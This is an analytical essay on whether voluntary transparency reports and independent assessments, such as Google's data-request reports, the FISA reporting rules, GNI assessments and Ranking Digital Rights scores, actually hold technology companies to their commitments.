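# Do voluntary transparency reports hold technology companies to their safety commitments?

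## What it would take for a public report to hold a company to a promise

A transparency report is a company's published account of its own conduct in a given area, usually issued at regular intervals. Google published the technology industry's first in 2010, on government demands for its users' data. Companies have since reported on the posts they remove, on disinformation and on the safety of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of these reports accompany a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law required the company to make. For example, leading AI developers made safety pledges to the White House in 2023. A company that formally joins a shared set of promises is called a signatory.

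Companies make some promises through a multistakeholder scheme, in which they share control with outside groups such as NGOs, academics and investors. A scheme may also include independent assessment, in which someone outside the company checks its claims. Schemes differ in who pays the assessor, what the assessor may see and how much of the result becomes public.

Publishing a report does not in itself hold a company to anything. In *Mixed traditions*, a study of telecommunications companies' reports, Ballard and Parsons (2022) distinguish transparency, which may involve only revealing information, from accountability, which often involves being compelled to reveal it and some formal or informal response afterwards.

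### From promise to penalty

A report can change a company's conduct only through seven steps, any of which can fail. The company makes a promise specific enough to be broken, and acts on it. Someone measures what the company did, the company publishes the measurement, and an outsider verifies it. A reader who is able to react then does so, and the reaction harms the company in some way.

A company can clearly break a promise to examine nine in ten complaints within a day, but not a promise to "take safety seriously." A company may be unable to keep even a precise promise for a while. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, reports that when sales of rollover-prone cars fell, carmakers could not respond quickly because a new design often took three to four years.

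Measurement fails in less obvious ways. *The Transparency Trap* (Hess, 2019), a review of research on corporate human rights reporting, finds that companies tend to count what is easy to count. The share of employees who have had human rights training is easy to calculate, but it does not show whether the training worked. Other figures can mislead. A company that records few violations of indigenous peoples' rights may be treating people well, but it may also be that the local government stops them from complaining or that the company's complaints procedure does not work.

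At the publication stage, the most common failure is leaving out bad news. One study in Hess's review compared 23 sustainability reports from energy and mining companies with 116 serious negative news events involving the same companies. The companies left out 54% of the events and covered another 36% very incompletely.

Outside checkers ought to catch such omissions, but they often have a reason to please the company. The director of one NGO told researchers that some auditors of factory conditions "will find nothing if you pay them to go and find nothing". A study of 112 British company reports found no relationship between outside assurance and the quality of the disclosure. A separate study linked assurance to a better place in *Newsweek*'s environmental reputation ranking. Hess argues that these results together suggest that assurance makes a report more credible without making it better.

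A report's effect also depends on whether its readers understand it. American employers must post data sheets about hazardous chemicals in the workplace, yet in one study workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Understanding is also of little use to readers who have no leverage over the company. Fung and colleagues observe that a company is unlikely to respond when families move away from its polluting factory, because their departure does not directly affect it. Bad publicity, demonstrations and unhappy employees have led polluters to promise to cut pollution.

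### How readers and companies respond to each other

Fung and colleagues center their account of disclosure on what they call an action cycle. A company discloses information, users consider it and change what they do, and the company notices the change and adjusts its conduct.

They also distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. If shoppers read a new nutrition label and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has had an effect on what they buy. But it has not been effective, because it has not achieved its purpose of reducing heart disease.

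In the book's terms, information becomes "embedded" when people use it in their ordinary decisions. The letter grades that Los Angeles restaurants display in their windows are a good example. Diners care about hygiene, see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, and understand it without help. The restaurant also has to notice that customers are reacting, and has to care. A policy is "doubly embedded" when both sides use the information in their decisions.

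They used published research to rate eight American policies. They rated corporate financial reporting, the restaurant grades and mortgage lending disclosure highly effective. They judged nutrition labels, factory pollution reports and workplace chemical notices moderately effective, and hospital safety reports and advance notice of plant closures ineffective. These ratings are their own interpretation of mixed evidence, and they list at least two studies that reached the opposite conclusion about the hospital reports.

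The mortgage case is perhaps the most instructive for technical safety reports, which few members of the public will read. Few mortgage applicants look at the lending data either, but community groups do. Banks become highly sensitive to these groups' complaints when they want to merge, because they must then satisfy a second law on lending to local communities. A report can therefore work with few readers if they have some power over the company.

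All eight policies were compulsory, however. In the book, voluntary disclosure is mainly what governments were trying to improve on, since companies have many incentives to leave out information. Parsons applied the same model to telecommunications companies' voluntary reports in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* and found them only somewhat effective.

### Four tests

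Anyone judging a reporting scheme can put four tests to it:

- **Accuracy:** whether what a report says is true and leaves out nothing that would change its meaning.
- **Comparability:** whether figures can be set side by side across companies or years because they measure the same thing.
- **Gaming:** whether the company has improved the reported figure without improving the conduct it is meant to measure.
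- **Follow-through:** whether the company did what it promised, as distinct from whether it reported.

A hypothetical company promises to examine at least 90% of safety complaints within a day. It receives 12,000 complaints a year, 10,000 through a web form and 2,000 by email. Its staff examine 9,200 of the web complaints in time, but only 400 of the emails.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 12,000 | 12,000 |
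| Complaints the company counts | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Complaints it reports as examined within a day | 9,200 | 11,400 |
| Published rate | 92% | 95% |
| Complaints staff really examined within a day | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| True rate | 80% | 80% |

The company calculated the 92% correctly, but the figure fails the test of accuracy because it leaves out emailed complaints, which hid the fact that the company had missed its target. In the second year the company counts every complaint, but it has software close 1,800 of them with an automatic reply and reports those as examined. This is gaming, because the published rate rises while the staff do the same amount of work as before. A competitor publishes a rate of 97%, but it measures from when an employee opens a complaint rather than when the user sends it, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. The company fails on follow-through in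 both years.

Real companies have done similar things. Fung and colleagues cite research on "paper reductions" in pollution, which factories achieved by changing their definitions or estimation methods. Hess describes a study of twelve mining companies that used the same reporting guidelines but measured the same issues on different scales.

### Reporting on a promise and keeping it

If the invented company had published the true figure of 80%, it would have reported honestly on a promise it had broken. Another company might keep its promise and publish nothing. Whether a company meets a reporting duty is therefore a separate question from whether it keeps its promise, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

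Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, graded technology companies' reports under the EU's code on disinformation by whether they supplied the information the code asked for. Mündges and Park stress that finding out whether the information was accurate, or whether the companies had carried out the measures, is a different task that takes expertise, research capacity and access to data.

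It can be hard to tell whether a company has met even the narrower duty. One study in Hess's review looked at 131 of the world's largest companies, which had stated how fully they met each indicator of the Global Reporting Initiative, the leading standard for sustainability reports. The companies consistently claimed to have disclosed more than they had. One claimed full compliance on child labour, where companies are supposed to report the operations at risk and the measures taken, but it had said only that it followed local law, an international convention and a United Nations compact.

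Reporting can also draw attention away from the conduct it is supposed to improve. In another case from the same review, after a company adopted the standard, its managers began to focus on disclosing more at the expense of improving the company's conduct. They cut short discussions with outside groups so the discussions would fit into that year's report.

A company can keep a promise that didn't change its behavior. If the invented company had really examined 91% of complaints within a day in the year before it promised 90%, it could report success every year without changing anything. This is the counterfactual problem. The effect of a promise is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the promise, and nobody can observe the latter. The problem is likely to be common with voluntary commitments, because companies choose what to promise and, as Fung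 and colleagues note, usually volunteer good news about themselves anyway.

Researchers can compare a company's conduct before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Neither comparison is conclusive. Companies that sign may already have been more careful, and a company may improve before its first report because it expects readers to react. Better evidence comes from cases where a company gave something up to keep its promise, for instance by delaying a product. A promise to continue an existing good practice still has some value, because outsiders can cite it if the company later backs away from the practice.

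### Self-regulation, co-regulation and statute

How much a broken promise costs depends partly on the law behind it. Mündges and Park adapt three models from earlier work by Stasi and Parcu:

- **Self-regulation** relies entirely on voluntary compliance, while public authorities mostly look on. Its weaknesses include a lack of accountability.
- **Co-regulation** means that companies and a regulator negotiate the rules, with some legal consequence for ignoring them. The danger is that the companies capture the regulator.
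- **Statute** means that lawmakers or regulators make the rules and the state enforces them. Such rules may lag behind the technology, and a government could use them to justify censorship.

The models overlap, and a scheme can move between them over time. Under pure self-regulation, a company may choose the promise, the measurement and the assessor, and any penalty comes only from customers, investors, employees or the press. A law can specify what the company must measure, give an outsider access and impose a fine.

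A bare legal duty to report achieves much less. France has required certain companies to report on their social and environmental conduct since 2001, but critics faulted the law for vague standards and a lack of penalties. A study of 81 companies, summarised by Hess, found that their reports grew longer and covered more subjects between 2004 and 2010, while the quality of the information stayed low. California's law on disclosing efforts against forced labour in supply chains has a similar problem. According to *Human Rights Disclosure and Due Diligence Laws*, many of the companies the law covers omit required information, and many have no disclosure statement at all.

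### The transparency trap and the case for a first step

Hess concludes from this record that a government falls into what he calls the transparency trap when it relies on general disclosure to improve companies' conduct and so does not consider other measures. General disclosure, such as a sustainability report, leaves a company wide freedom over what to include. Reporting can then take the place of better conduct. Disclosure laws cost the state little, appeal to legislators of every party and let them feel they have acted. Companies may welcome these laws too. Hess cites LeBaron and Rühmkorf, who argue that businesses lobbied for Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015, which includes a reporting duty, to avoid something stricter.

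Most of his evidence comes from outside the technology industry. There is some reason to think it applies there too, because Reid, Ringel and Pendleton class technology companies' transparency reports as a form of corporate social responsibility reporting. In *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, Furl summarises their argument that these reports are unregulated and generally lend the companies legitimacy.

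One reply is that disclosure is a first step towards standards. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) write in *Transparency Policies*, a policy brief, that transparency systems always begin as imperfect compromises and have to improve. France fits this account. Sixteen years after its reporting law, it adopted a second law that obliges companies to publish and follow a plan for preventing human rights abuses and gives victims a right to a civil remedy. According to Rights CoLab's *Bringing Teeth to Mandatory Business and Human Rights Rules*, observers generally regard laws of the second kind as more effective than disclosure laws. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Setting Higher Standards* (2024) recommends national bodies with the expertise and powers to define and assess company conduct. Hess accepts disclosure as a complement to other regulation and objects only to its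 use as a substitute.

But the second step may not come, or may not last. Fung and colleagues found that transparency systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. Those that grew stronger had the support of organised users, benefited at least some of the disclosing companies and provided information that people could understand. *HRR and the UNGP* (Backer, 2025) describes the scaling back of EU measures that might have counted as the first stage of comprehensive mandatory duties. The French sequence does not prove that the early reports caused the later law.

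The disagreement is over a political question, whether the existence of reports makes a government more or less likely to set a binding standard later. Hess has strong evidence that the reports are of poor quality, but his evidence on the political question is much weaker, and his main case is the British lobbying.

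## Reports on government demands for user data since 2010

In April 2010 Google launched an online tool that showed how often governments had asked it to hand over user data or remove content. The first figures covered the second half of 2009 and were listed by country. In its launch post, Google (2010) predicted that greater transparency would lead to less censorship, and linked the tool to its commitment to the Global Network Initiative, a multistakeholder scheme on privacy and free expression.

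In the first version of its report, Google left out countries that had made fewer than 30 requests for user data in criminal cases, as Search Engine Land noted, and did not publish how often it had handed over data. It said it would add that later and update the figures every six months, and it did both. These promises were about reporting and did not commit Google to refuse any particular request.

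Few companies followed at first. Ballard and Parsons cite a count of technology companies publishing such reports worldwide, which rose from two in 2012 to 71 in 2020. Much of the growth came after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on American surveillance. The documents named companies that had supplied data in response to government demands. New America's *A Spotlight on Transparency* describes a crisis of consumer confidence, after which many companies pushed for the right to report on intelligence requests. Congress authorised such reporting in 2015, and almost all the major online services then began to publish reports.

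### What companies count

A typical report gives the number of requests, the number of accounts they concerned and the share of requests that led the company to disclose data. According to Google's *Global requests for user information*, governments made 236,520 requests in the first half of 2024, concerning 510,794 accounts. Google disclosed at least some data in 82% of cases.

Google's figures are hard to compare with other companies'. Its *Requests for User Information* counts a request among the 82% that led to disclosure even if Google objected to part of it and handed over only the rest. The other 18% combines requests that Google refused with requests for which it had no data. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* separates the two. Law enforcement agencies made 27,412 requests about Microsoft's consumer services in the second half of 2025. Microsoft disclosed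 the content of communications in about 5% of cases and only other data, such as subscriber details, in 61%. It rejected 21% and found no data for 13%.

Microsoft's disclosure rate would be 66% by Google's method, or 76% without the requests for which Microsoft found no data. Google's published total does not allow the same correction, so the gap between Google's 82% and Microsoft's 66% does not show which company resists more.

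A company's overall disclosure rate can also change simply because different governments are asking for data. In late 2010, Google disclosed data in response to 94% of American requests but only 56% of French ones, according to ITPro's *Google grants 72 per cent of UK Government data requests*.

The number of accounts does not equal the number of people either. If police name the same Gmail account in a subpoena and later in a search warrant, Google counts it twice. It also counts accounts that turn out not to exist. Google says it would rather overcount than undercount.

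The Canadian government tried to standardise the reports through voluntary guidelines. The law professor Michael Geist (2016) described documents showing that many companies resisted the privacy commissioner's recommendations for more detail on warrants for subscriber information. The telecommunications company Rogers objected that providing some details would require significant changes to its systems. Google and Microsoft wanted the guidelines to match global standards because both companies report on dozens of countries.

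Two smaller Canadian companies, Shaw and Videotron, later cited the guidelines to justify reporting in bands of 0–100, but did not adopt the rest of them. Ballard and Parsons call the result an illusion of transparency, because a reader cannot tell whether a company received any requests.

### What the reports left out before 2014

The Snowden leaks offer an unusual test of the reports' accuracy because they drew attention to demands that companies had been unable to report separately. These demands were made under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets the US government obtain orders from a special court compelling companies to hand over users' communications. Google's report contained no FISA figures, but it did give rough figures for national security letters, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) uses to demand basic subscriber information but not the content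 of messages.

Google's worldwide total of accounts covered by government requests excludes American national security requests, and this omission was large. When the companies published their first FISA figures in February 2014, SecurityWeek reported that the requests had covered between 9,000 and 10,000 Google accounts in the first half of 2013. Google's published total for the same months was 42,500 accounts, so the missing number was equal to more than a fifth of the published one. Even if Google counted everything else correctly, a reader who took its total as a guide to government access would have been misled.

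Secrecy rules explain most of this. In *Shedding some light on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requests*, Salgado (2014), Google's legal director for law enforcement, wrote that the Justice Department had opposed publishing the figures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence maintained in *General Eric Holder on New Reporting Methods for National Security Orders* (2014) that the figures had been properly classified until January 2014.

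Google had also pressed for permission to publish more within days of the first leaks. In *Asking the U.S. government to allow Google to publish more national security*, its chief legal officer, Drummond (2013), told the government that its secrecy rules were fuelling speculation about unfettered access to users' data. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn all took the matter to the surveillance court.

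Before the case ended, companies could choose between two ways of reporting government demands, according to a letter included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014). Since the summer of 2013, the government had allowed them to publish either a single total for all demands, including FISA orders, in bands of 1,000, or exact figures for criminal cases and banded figures for national security letters. Companies that chose the second option had to leave out FISA orders entirely. Google's report continued to exclude FISA requests until February 2014.

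Microsoft wrongly states in its current report that American providers could not report any information about national security demands before 2014. The Justice Department's letter contradicts this.

### National security figures in bands

In January 2014 the government settled with the five companies. The settlement let them either report FISA orders separately in bands of 1,000 or report all national security demands together in bands of 250. Facebook (2014) used the first option to publish separate ranges for requests that sought account content and requests that did not.

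Congress enacted a revised version of these rules in 2015. The U.S. Code sets out four formats, and in each a company may report the number of demands and the number of "customer selectors", meaning identifiers such as account names.

| Width of band | Frequency | Detail allowed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Twice a year | Letters, FISA content and FISA non-content separately, with some further breakdown | About six months for FISA data |
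| 500 | Twice a year | The same three categories without the further breakdown | About six months for FISA data |
| 250 | Twice a year | One combined total | None |
| 100 | Once a year | One combined total | One year |

A company that reports in narrower bands must give less detail, and one that uses the narrowest bands must also wait longer to report. Under the two formats with the widest bands, a company must wait 540 days before counting the first order for a product that the government had not previously targeted. Readers therefore learn late, if at all, that the government has targeted a new service.

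Reporting figures in bands of 500 can make small numbers useless, though it has little effect on large ones. Microsoft reported 0–499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, affecting 33,500–33,999 accounts. The range for accounts is precise to within about 1.5%, but the range for orders is consistent with anything from one order covering every account to 499 orders covering about 67 accounts each. The number of orders could rise from 10 to 400 without changing the published figure.

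In 2014 Salgado called the new rules a step in the right direction, but Google still wanted to publish precise numbers. Microsoft also objects to the remaining limits.

### What the reports changed at telecommunications companies

Parsons looked for changes in both companies and governments, and judged telecommunications companies' reports only somewhat effective. Companies may, for example, revise their reports to include more information, according to the summary of his article in Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017). Parsons also credits the reports with increasing outside groups' interest, but finds them largely ineffective at making governments more accountable.

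Ballard and Parsons later scored the reports of thirteen companies in Canada, Britain and the United States, and found some cases where companies went further than publishing a fuller report. After sharp criticism, Verizon promised to notify users of outside requests for their information unless the law forbids it. TekSavvy, a Canadian internet provider, changed policies in response to questions from outside groups. But Ballard and Parsons did not test whether better reports generally lead to more accountable conduct.

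Even where companies changed their practices, the reports may not have been the cause. In *Rogers releases third annual transparency report*, Laura Tribe welcomed the fact that Rogers now required a court order before giving customer information to the police. But Rogers may simply have been following the law. Geist argued, in remarks on openparliament.ca, that the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in the Spencer case had made clear that the police needed court orders.

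More troublingly, Parsons found that reports can conceal as much as they reveal, even when companies make them comparable. Canadian companies, he found, routinely left out the help they gave government surveillance when no law required them to give it. A company might publish an exact count of the warrants it received without mentioning that its staff had advised the police on what to ask for. The Canadian companies chose to leave this information out, whereas secrecy law had kept FISA figures out of Google's report.

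He expects reports to become more comparable either through consultation with outside groups or after a crisis that leads government or industry to adopt a standard. The American response to Snowden's leaks fits the second route, but the resulting standard also set tight legal limits on what companies could reveal.

### Reports as a search for legitimacy

Amanda Reid, Evan Ringel and Shanetta Pendleton offer an explanation of why companies publish transparency reports anyway. They collected 88 reports with data for 2021 from companies in 22 countries. Two coders classified each report by its stated motive, how the company presented itself, the audience it addressed and how it communicated with that audience.

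Three quarters of the companies presented themselves as advocates for users and protectors of their data, and another 23% as passive or reluctant, with little choice but to obey lawful demands. Customers were a main audience in 87 of the 88 reports. Most companies used the reports to tell customers about their own conduct, and only 22% invited a dialogue.

Reid and her colleagues interpret these patterns through legitimacy theory, which holds that companies try to show that they meet society's expectations. On this reading, a report helps a leading company justify its market power and helps a smaller one show that it follows industry norms. Companies commonly present themselves either as protectors, which earns them credit for defending users, or as complying reluctantly, which can direct users' anger at the government.

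They also call the reports "fractional transparency". Companies disclose what governments ask of them, and sometimes which posts they remove, but not their own data collection, profiling or targeted advertising. Users therefore learn little from the reports about what companies do with their data when no government is involved.

The study is better evidence about how companies present themselves than about what the reports achieve. The coders judged a company's position mainly from the introduction to its report, and the study did not measure whether readers believed it. Companies can also seek legitimacy and genuinely resist the government at the same time. Those that sued the US government had reputations to repair, but their lawsuits produced figures that the public had not seen.

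### Whom the reports restrained

Google originally hoped that publicity would restrain governments, but there is little sign of this in its figures. Governments made almost nineteen times as many requests in the first half of 2024 as in the second half of 2009. Google also gained users over those years, so publicity may still have deterred some requests. The US government's clearest concession was agreeing to let companies publish FISA figures, which followed a leak and lawsuits. Earlier reports helped a little, since Drummond could point out that publishing figures on national security letters had done no harm.

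The evidence on the companies is mixed. Google disclosed data in response to 94% of American requests in late 2010, but only 83% in early 2013. MPR News' *Governments mining Google for more personal data* (2013) linked the decline to Google's belief that governments often lacked a legal justification for their requests. Worldwide, the disclosure rate fell from 76% in late 2010 to 60% in late 2016, but rose to 82% by early 2024.

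Neither the fall nor the rise in Google's disclosure rate reliably shows a change in how much the company resisted requests. The rate falls when agencies ask about accounts that do not exist, and it rises when they learn to write valid requests. A company could also game the rate, lowering it by counting defective requests that it had previously ignored. Google, however, counts partial disclosures, which raises its rate.

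The reports seem to have restrained companies slightly and governments hardly at all. Customers and campaigners can embarrass a company into notifying users or publishing more. They have much less leverage over police and intelligence agencies, which don't depend on customers.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

Large technology companies now publish these reports routinely. Microsoft has published figures for the second half of 2025, and Apple's *Transparency Report* covers the first half of that year. Google's half-yearly series also extends into 2025, according to Maynard's *Google User Data Requests*, an independent copy of the company's data. American national security figures still appear only in ranges. British law imposes similar limits, so Microsoft reports requests under the Investigatory Powers Act in ranges of 500, after a six-month delay.

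Companies can still stop publishing these reports. Twitter published no report for 2022 after Elon Musk bought it. Among the British companies Ballard and Parsons examined, Vodafone had published no disclosure statement since 2015, and BT left a four-year gap between reports. Bell Canada had never published one.

AI developers have begun to publish such reports too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one that covers demands for users' prompts. For the first half of 2025, the company listed no requests for content or other data and no emergency requests.

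## The Global Network Initiative's independent assessments

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which Google cited when it launched its first report in 2010, arranges outside checks on its member companies' voluntary commitments. Each company lets an assessor read internal documents, interview staff and examine how it responded to particular government demands. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making enough of an effort to follow the group's principles, but the public sees only a summary.

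### Who belongs and what companies promise

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2013), an American digital rights group that helped negotiate GNI, recalled that trust between internet companies and human rights groups was at an all-time low in 2006. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about the journalist Shi Tao, which led to his arrest and conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Two years later, 22 founding members launched GNI. It had 125 members by the end of 2025, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026).

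Members are companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors. All four groups have seats on the board, so companies help to judge one another alongside groups that often criticise them. The board's vice chair, Usama Khilji, describes a commitment to consensus. If someone questions the independence of an assessor that a company has chosen, the board decides the matter by simple majority.

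According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, its principles on free expression and privacy say that companies should obey the law wherever they operate and also respect international human rights. Where the two conflict, a company should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm. It might interpret a government demand narrowly, ask for more information or go to court. A company can therefore hand over data without breaking its promise, which makes the promise much harder to test than a target of examining nine in ten complaints within a day.

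### How an assessment works

A new member assesses itself after one year and presents the result to the board. Independent assessments follow every two to three years. The procedure in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) gives the company a say at almost every stage.

GNI trains and accredits the assessors. The company picks an accredited assessor and agrees the cost and timetable with it directly. GNI limits assessors to customary fees and requires them to follow a policy on gifts. For twelve months after an assessment, the people who carried it out may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an assessor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason not to offend the company.

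The first part of the assessment, the process review, is a long questionnaire about the company's policies and who is responsible for them. One question covers how the company's board oversees its work on the principles, and the suggested length for the answer is 50 words. The company may draft most of the answers itself. The assessor then checks them, asks for evidence and takes responsibility for the final text. If nothing important has changed since the last assessment, the assessor may reuse the old wording.

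In the second part, the assessor checks whether staff follow the policies, usually through eight case studies. GNI suggests that four should concern specific government demands, with at least two on free expression and two on privacy. At least two others should show how the company assessed risks in advance and what it did as a result. The assessor bases each case study on original documents and interviews with the people who handled the case.

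GNI's non-company members and the company both propose cases. The company and the assessor then agree on a list. If they leave out a case that the non-company members recommended, the assessor must explain why in the report. This makes it harder for a company to avoid an embarrassing subject, although the explanation stays inside GNI.

The company sees the draft report twice and can correct errors and remove confidential information each time. A law firm also checks the report for antitrust problems. A task force of GNI members then reads it and meets the company and the assessor. At this meeting, the assessor may not reveal non-public information that is not in the report, and members may not ask for it. The task force makes an initial decision, and the board makes the final one. According to *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025), the board did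 all of this itself until the fifth cycle.

GNI's annual report then gives the board's decision on each company and summarizes the lessons learned. Companies can keep any non-public information out of the report. Each company must also publicly report its own result within six months, in any format. GNI groups the published cases together and removes many of the names because, according to its *Assessment Reports* page, companies need to be able to keep resisting excessive government demands.

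### The good-faith standard

The board has to decide whether each company has made a "good faith effort" to put the principles into practice, "with improvement over time". The Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that five companies were "compliant" with its principles, and explained that the word meant only that they had made this effort. A casual reader could easily have taken it to mean that the companies had handled government demands properly.

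Judging companies by their effort is defensible because they do not control what governments demand, and may have to obey an order after doing everything they can to resist it. If GNI judged only outcomes, a company in a repressive country could fail however hard it tried.

But the standard can't show how often a company gives in to improper demands. GNI acknowledges in its FAQ that its board cannot determine whether a company acts appropriately on each of the thousands of requests it receives every year. Google now gets hundreds of thousands a year, while a typical assessment has eight case studies. One case can cover several similar incidents, but the participants choose cases for being difficult or instructive, so even a perfect record in all eight would be weak evidence of how the company handles its other requests.

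The standard also makes it hard to compare companies. A company with weak procedures can pass by improving them, and it gets the same result as a company with much stronger procedures. The decision is a yes or a no, so readers cannot tell how close a company came to failing.

### The results of five cycles

| Cycle | Companies assessed | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 3 | Google, Microsoft and Yahoo |
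| 2015/16 | 5 | The same three, with Facebook and LinkedIn |
| 2018/19 | 11 | Four internet companies, six telecommunications operators and the equipment maker Nokia |
| 2021/22 | 11 | BT and Ericsson joined; Millicom and Telefónica no longer took part |
| 2024–26 | 6 in 2025, more in 2026 | Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom in 2025 |

In the fourth cycle, assessors read thousands of pages, conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). That is about ten interviews and eight cases for each of the eleven companies. The board decided that all eleven were making good-faith efforts, and gave them recommendations.

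*Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* (Aung, 2024) describes several changes GNI made for the fifth cycle. Assessors now also look at how companies check their AI features for risks to human rights. They can save work by relying partly on audits that EU law requires of companies. GNI does not publish its guidance on when a legal requirement can replace one of its own, citing safety and other reasons.

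GNI planned to finish this cycle's assessments in 2025, but it assessed several companies, including Microsoft and Nokia, in 2026 and will publish information about those in 2027. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes recommendations from the first six assessments. GNI advised Zoom to set up a dedicated human rights function under senior direction, and the Wikimedia Foundation to write down standard procedures for responding to government demands. These are fairly basic measures, so the assessments do find real gaps. But the recommendations concern how the organisations are run, and users cannot learn from them whether either organisation mishandled a demand.

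GNI appears never to have found a company non-compliant. Its board passed all five companies in 2016 and all eleven in 2023, and no failure is publicly known from the other cycles. This may be because companies that join are already more careful than others, or because the prospect of an assessment leads them to fix problems in advance. The standard is also lenient, and companies sit on the board that applies it. The public record is too thin to show which of these factors matters most.

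If a company did fail, the board could order corrective steps, place it under special review and eventually expel it. But a company can leave whenever it likes. Telefónica left in 2022, and Vodafone and MTN left in 2024–25, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). Vodafone promised to keep following the principles, but GNI no longer checks whether it does. Other companies are still joining, including AppLogic Networks in November 2026.

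### What assessors cannot see

A company can withhold information from its assessor because the law forbids disclosure, because lawyers' advice is privileged, or to protect users' privacy, contracts or its competitive position. It must tell the assessor what kinds of information it is withholding, as specifically as practicable. The assessor must then state in the report whether it had enough access and describe any case where missing information materially affected its work. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on the assessor knowing that something is missing.

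EFF resigned from GNI over this problem on October 10, 2013, a few months after the Snowden leaks began and before GNI had finished its first cycle. In its letter, EFF argued that companies could not talk about the secret orders they had received from the US government, and that no audit, "no matter how independent", would uncover the security weaknesses this secret government activity produced. EFF was therefore no longer willing to put its name to joint statements that relied on what companies told GNI. It still credited GNI and similar efforts with making companies more aware of the risks of surveillance and censorship.

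According to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*, GNI replied that the secret orders showed how government secrecy constrained companies. It said this made its work more important, that it was already pressing governments to allow more disclosure, and that it had just admitted six new members and observers. GNI's reply did not answer EFF's objection that an assessor could approve a company without knowing about its most serious compromises.

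The objection still has force because an assessor cannot examine an order that the company is legally barred from discussing, even though the 2014 settlement let companies publish rough totals for secret American orders. GNI also discourages participants from choosing cases that the company can't describe in enough detail. This improves the discussions, but it means the most secret demands are among the least likely to become case studies.

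A second member left for broader reasons in February 2016. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, wrote that GNI lacked the resources, staff and shared vision it needed. One of their main requests was a credible, transparent system for evaluating whether companies complied with human rights standards. They saw too little willingness among the board and members to address these problems. GNI has since widened participation in its reviews and published its toolkit, but the assessment reports remain confidential.

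### Scoring companies from public documents

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a research group that published its first index in 2015, assesses companies without needing their cooperation. Its researchers read what a company has published and score the company on more than 300 aspects of its policies, covering corporate governance, free expression and privacy. The 2025 index covered 14 large technology companies and 43 of their services, according to RDR's *Executive Summary* (2025). The 2026 index covered 12 telecommunications companies.

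No company scored well in the 2025 ranking. Microsoft led with 50%, followed by Google's parent company, Alphabet, with 49% and Meta with 47%, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. Three years earlier, none of the 14 companies ranked had earned a passing grade, although the average had risen slightly. Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) describes companies that were failing to progress and in some cases becoming less transparent. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were exceptions and disclosed more about their governance, according to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025).

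Telecommunications companies started with lower scores and improved more clearly. Their average score rose from 29 out of 100 in 2022 to 34 in 2026, and nine of the 12 improved. Orange gained almost nine points, partly by publishing new policies on advertising. But Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T, the top three in 2022, all scored lower. Comparisons with earlier years need some care, because RDR added indicators in 2020 that lowered most companies' scores.

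Companies have clearly changed their published policies since RDR began scoring them, but it is much less clear that the scores caused the changes. RDR itself suggests that recent gains in Africa, Asia and Latin America may reflect an EU directive on sustainability reporting, which became a common benchmark for multinationals even outside Europe. The largest improvements were in areas the directive emphasised, such as board oversight and risk management. RDR found no comparable progress on matters that affect users more directly, such as how companies handle government pressure.

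Companies can also score well by describing a procedure without publishing its results. In 2026 the Latin American operator América Móvil did best on explaining how it handled government demands, but did not publish how many censorship requests it had received. This example comes from Ndiwalana's *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*, RDR's own commentary on its results.

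### Confidential access or public scores

MTN, a South African telecommunications company, has been through both kinds of evaluation. It leaves government surveillance demands in Iran out of its transparency reports. Its first report included them and showed that Iran made by far the most demands for user data, but MTN later removed that report and published a version without the Iranian figures. It argues that it cannot influence decisions at its Iranian subsidiary because it owns only 49%. RDR criticised the omission but still ranked MTN second in 2026 because of what it had published elsewhere.

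A GNI assessor is better placed to investigate something like this, since it can question staff and ask for internal records. In its first assessment of MTN, completed in 2025, GNI praised the company's commitment to digital rights and the practical design of its staff handbook, and recommended a simpler version for regional employees. Because companies can keep non-public information out of GNI's reports, outsiders cannot tell from such praise how MTN dealt with the hardest demands. Because of MTN's departure, GNI also will not check whether the company follows the advice.

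GNI's method is therefore better for checking whether companies follow through on their commitments, while RDR's is better for comparing companies. Anyone can check RDR's scores against the documents and use them to put pressure on a company, and the scores can go down as well as up. GNI can learn what a company did in a particular case, but its members cannot freely use what they learn to criticise the company in public. For a customer or investor choosing between companies, RDR's shallower evidence is probably more useful than a pass that every known candidate has received.

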